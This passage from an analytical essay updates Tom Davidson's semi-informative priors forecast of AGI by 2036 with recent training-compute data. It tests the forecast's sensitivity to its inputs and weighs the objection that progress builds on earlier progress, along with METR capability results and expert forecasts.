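That forecast was too low. The conservative case implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, the most of any known run. So almost all of the growth expected over sixteen years happened in about five.

Spending has passed the conservative figure too. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is much of the way to $1 billion, the 2036 figure Davidson used in his overall 8% estimate.

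The aggressive case has also been too slow so far. It implies that the compute used in the largest training run grows about 2.5-fold a year on average, but Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a similar rate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. If the largest run's compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the aggressive case's 2036 level around the end of 2029.

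Training compute may not keep growing that fast. About a third of its growth since 2018 came from developers training models for longer, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer.

We can redo the X = 5 example with these figures. Suppose there is no AGI by the end of 2026 and Grok 4's run is still the largest. P is then 17.7 + 3.2, or 20.9. If the largest run doubles every year until 2036, it adds 3.0 powers of ten, and the chance of AGI in those ten years is

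3.0/(27.3 + 20.9 + 3.0), or 5.9%.

Updating the other three models in the same way gives about 7% for the lifetime anchor, 10% for the evolutionary anchor and 16% for the log-uniform model, with an average of about 10%. A larger undisclosed run would change these figures only slightly. Fivefold growth for the whole decade would give 13% with X = 5, but that is probably unaffordable, because the last run would cost tens of trillions of dollars even if compute became a hundred times cheaper. All of these are our calculations.

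Someone who kept the conservative estimate of the 2036 compute level would now get a probability of only 0.2%, because the largest training run has almost reached that level. A forecaster who counts trials in compute therefore has to update the expected growth in compute as well as the number of failed trials.

The failure to reach AGI since 2020 changes the estimates little. The chance of AGI from the next tenfold increase in compute was 2.2% in 2020 and is 2.0% after Grok 4. Even the estimate from the lifetime anchor barely changes, although the largest run is now 500 times the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. By our calculation, the chance of AGI by this point under that anchor was only about 53%, compared with 50% at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who thinks this overshoot should count heavily against the lifetime hypothesis would need a different distribution.

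Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but it was too hard to measure in 2021. Measuring it is becoming easier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. Total compute may also be growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who switched to total compute would probably count fewer trials per year, and would also have to recount the failures since 1956.

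The 11% growth rate for research is harder to update because AI systems now do some of the work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes sharply rising spending on AI coding inside OpenAI and a growing role for AI in mathematics papers, so counting people or papers no longer measures research effort as well as it did. Davidson set aside the possibility of AI doing research when he argued that the number of researchers must eventually level off.

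If work done by AI counts as research, the number of trials could rise quickly. Each doubling of total research counts as about 16.5 normal years. Starting from the end of 2026, with 11% growth until then, one doubling would have a 3.4% chance of producing AGI and two would have a 6.5% chance, whether they took a decade or a single year.

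## How to test the estimate, and the objections to it

Since 1/300 is the middle of a wide range, we can test the estimate by seeing how much the forecast changes across that range. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/(N + 79), where 1/N is the first-trial probability. We calculated the last column below from the same formula, with ten years left instead of sixteen.

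| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.93% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 0.32% |

When N is much larger than 79, the 2021 forecast is close to 16/N, so doubling the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/500 nearly doubles the forecast, from 1.5% to 2.8%. When N is small, the 79 makes up much of the denominator, so doubling the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/50 only raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%. The forecast can't go above 20% however high the first-trial probability is, because 64 failures greatly lower the forecast of anyone who expected early success.

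Across the range that Davidson prefers, from 1/1000 to 1/100, a tenfold difference in the first-trial probability becomes a sixfold difference in the forecast.

### Varying the other inputs

| Change to the yearly model | Starting from 1/100 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one virtual success, start in 1956) | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 virtual successes | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
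| 10 virtual successes | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Start in 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Start in 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Start in 5000 BC, all years equal | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| Start in 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Using more virtual successes makes little difference when the first-trial probability is 1/300. Even if failures had no effect on the estimate, sixteen years at 1/300 a year would give only 5.2%. Very low values matter more, and 0.1 virtual successes would cut the forecast to 1.6%. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, helped Davidson connect the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI closely resembled one class of projects that were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty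 and use more virtual successes. Davidson has several loosely related classes, which justify fewer.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of halving the virtual successes. A forecaster who wants a 50% chance of success in the first hundred years needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 with one virtual success, but closer to 1/50 with half of one. The forecast for 2036 then falls only from 8.9% to 8.0%, rather than to 6.4%. The number of virtual successes matters more over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 in both cases, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 33% with one virtual success and 23% with half of one.

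The start-time matters most when the first-trial probability is high. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures from the count, which raises the forecast from 12% to 19% at 1/50 but barely changes it at 1/1000. Davidson considers 2000 because that is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. Someone who starts at 1/100 and also thinks that earlier research had no real chance therefore gets a higher forecast than from either opinion alone.

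The argument for a very early start is that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would nearly rule out AGI by 2036, but it would also assume that a year in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as 2020. Davidson instead weights years by world population, economic growth, or technological progress, which he measures by French income per person. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a forecast of about 3% under all three methods.

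With one virtual success, choosing an earlier start date has the same effect on forecasts as lowering the first-trial probability. Starting at 1/100 in 5000 BC and adding 139 failures before 1956 gives the same forecasts as starting at 1/239 in 1956. A forecaster who worries about the earlier centuries can therefore keep the 1956 start and lower the first-trial probability.

### The hyperprior and the 8% estimate

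A forecaster who can't choose between several sets of inputs can give each a weight and average the forecasts. Davidson calls one complete set of inputs an update rule, and the weights over several rules a hyperprior. The weights have to change as years pass without AGI, because the probability that AGI would have arrived already differs between rules. The forecaster revises them by multiplying each weight by the probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 under that rule, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

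Suppose you begin with equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 years in a row without AGI was 61% at 1/100 and 94% at 1/1000, so the weights become 39% and 61%. The average forecast falls only from 5.2% to 4.4%, because those 64 years are only about one and a half times as likely at the bottom of Davidson's range as at the top. The history of AI is therefore weak evidence about the first-trial probability.

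Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, but an example with a button changed his mind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and a 50% chance that each press makes a sound half the time. If you never revise those weights, you will give every press a 25% chance of a sound. Over three presses, that gives a 58% chance of hearing at least one sound, which contradicts the 50% chance that the button never makes one.

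The hyperprior can also include a rule that AGI is impossible. If that rule starts with 20% of the weight and the rest is on a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% by the end of 2020, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. At 1/10 the weight on impossibility rises much more, to 67%, as it did with Laplace's rule. The forecast is then only 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% at 1/50. By our calculation, when trials are years counted from 1956 and impossibility starts at 20%, the highest forecast that any first-trial probability can give is about 8%, near 1/33.

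Davidson's overall estimate combines all three ways of counting trials, with the largest training run costing $1 billion by 2036. We have reconstructed how each part contributes:

| Rule | Initial weight | Weight at the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, from 1/300 | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years, from 1/300 | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
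| Compute, converted from 1/300 | 5% | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total is 7.4%. Davidson prints 7.5% in one place and 7.3% in another, and describes the result as about 8%.

The evolutionary anchor contributes the most to the overall estimate, although it has only 15% of the initial weight and doesn't use the 1/300 estimate. The overall estimate is therefore less sensitive to the first-trial probability than the yearly forecast is. If we change only the first-trial probability, the overall estimate falls to about 5% with 1/1000 and rises to about 10% with 1/100.

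A reader could easily miss this. The summary table lists a 15% weight on a start-time of 2000, but a footnote explains that this weight belongs to the evolutionary anchor, which has its own late start. The split of the compute weight appears only in an appendix. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the report's reviewers, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers dig for them, and his complaint seems fair here.

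The published range of 1% to 18% comes from changing many inputs at once. The low end starts from 1/1000, puts no weight on compute and gives AGI a 20% chance of being impossible. The high end starts from 1/100, puts most of its weight on late start-times and assumes a $100 billion training run. Davidson calls both ends quite extreme. For 2100, the low, central and high settings give 5%, 20% and 35%. Neither range is a confidence interval in the usual sense, since he doesn't estimate how likely the right answer is to fall inside it.

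Averaging forecasts into one number also discards information that some decisions need. For example, there might be five equally credible forecasts, four of which put AGI far away and one of which puts it close. A precaution is worth 3 if AGI is close and 0 if it is far away, while doing nothing is worth 1 in both cases. The precaution has an average value of 0.6, so someone who maximises expected value does nothing. But doing nothing is worse than the precaution by 2 if AGI is close, while the precaution is worse by only 1 if AGI is far away. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret therefore takes the precaution, and they need the separate forecasts to work this out.

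These tests vary the inputs, but they can't show whether forecasts made this way come true. Davidson suggested checking that by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to them, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. He left this for future work.

### Progress that builds on earlier progress

A more basic objection is that inventing something isn't like drawing lottery tickets. In Davidson's yearly model, AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year, whereas most inventions are less likely to arrive in the first year than later. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb however hard they tried, because they lacked the materials and knew almost nothing about electricity. Other people had been building incandescent lamps for decades before Edison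 made them a commercial success. His search for a filament, in which he tried thousands of plant materials, did resemble a series of lottery draws, but it came at the end of a long process. On this view, the first-trial probability is assigned to a year in which AGI was impossible.

Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. One simple fix is to start counting later, say in 1966 if you think the first ten years had no chance of producing AGI, but the probability would then jump from zero. A better fix is to assume that AGI requires several separate achievements and give each its own first-trial probability.

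With two achievements, for example, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 to keep the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, the same as with a single achievement at 1/300. The chance of having both is then 15.4% by the end of 2020 and 20.0% by the end of 2036. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance by 2036 is

(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%.

This is higher than the original 4.2%. With a hundred achievements it is 6.9%. Requiring more achievements makes early success less likely, so if the hundred-year chance stays the same, more of it has to fall in later decades. Davidson found the same pattern, but stronger, when he simulated steps that must happen in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance exceeds the original model's after about fifty years.

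This answers much of the objection. You can treat 1/300 as a convenient way to express a 25% chance in a hundred years, and ignore what it implies about 1956. But this depends on keeping the hundred-year chance fixed, and someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred separate achievements may well want to lower it. If we keep the chance over 500 years fixed instead, and assume a hundred achievements are needed, someone who started at 1/300 gets a 2.9% chance of AGI by 2036. For someone who started at 1/1000, the forecast falls from 1.5% to about 0.1%. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in such a pessimistic view, but he gives it some weight by raising the probability he assigns to AGI being impossible.

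The forecasts also stay close to the original only because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain. In the example with two achievements, the 5.4% is an average over two situations. The chance of getting both by 2036 would be only 0.8% if both were still missing at the end of 2020, but 8.9% if one was already done. These forecasts differ by a factor of eleven, which is more than the difference produced by Davidson's full preferred range for the first-trial probability.

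In the model with separate achievements, success in one gives no information about the others. Davidson points out that even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 tasks, the model's probability for the last three would depend only on how long they had remained undone. That seems wrong for AI, where one method has often worked on many different tasks.

### What AI systems can already do

Davidson concedes that, for some people, the evidence he left out about the state of AI is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought including it would lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI systems were still far from running a company or doing scientific research. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Since 2025 has now passed without AGI, that reduction no longer requires any judgment about what AI systems can do.

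Today the excluded evidence points the other way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks. These are mostly software tasks, so they cover much less than AGI does, but the results are still much more informative than knowing only that nobody has built AGI yet.

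Some expert forecasts are now far above Davidson's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which is an easier target than AGI as Davidson defines it. Davidson's later work drew on evidence that his semi-informative priors report left out. In his model of how AI could automate its own development, AGI arrives by about 2040.

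We can calculate how strong the evidence must be to move from the prior to a forecast like Legg's. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds of an event by how much more likely the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 failures, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370. To raise that to 65%, the evidence would have to be about 700 times as likely if AGI is coming in 2027 as if it isn't. Part of that gap exists because Legg's forecast is for an easier target, which deserves a higher first-trial probability. With 1/50, the factor would be about 220.

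Test results would have to be very strong evidence to justify factors this large, but such factors aren't absurd. In the yearly model, if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027 it is probably centuries away, and in most of those cases we wouldn't expect AI systems in 2026 to be doing a day's skilled work. Someone who distrusts the tests, or who thinks the last steps will be much harder than the earlier ones, should use a smaller factor. If the evidence were 50 times as likely with AGI arriving in 2027 as without it, the chance of AGI that year would be about 12%.

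The choice of first-trial probability matters less than the judgment of how strong the evidence is. Someone who started at 1/1000 instead of 1/300 would need evidence about three times as strong to reach the same 65%, but reasonable people could disagree about the strength of the evidence by much more than a factor of three.
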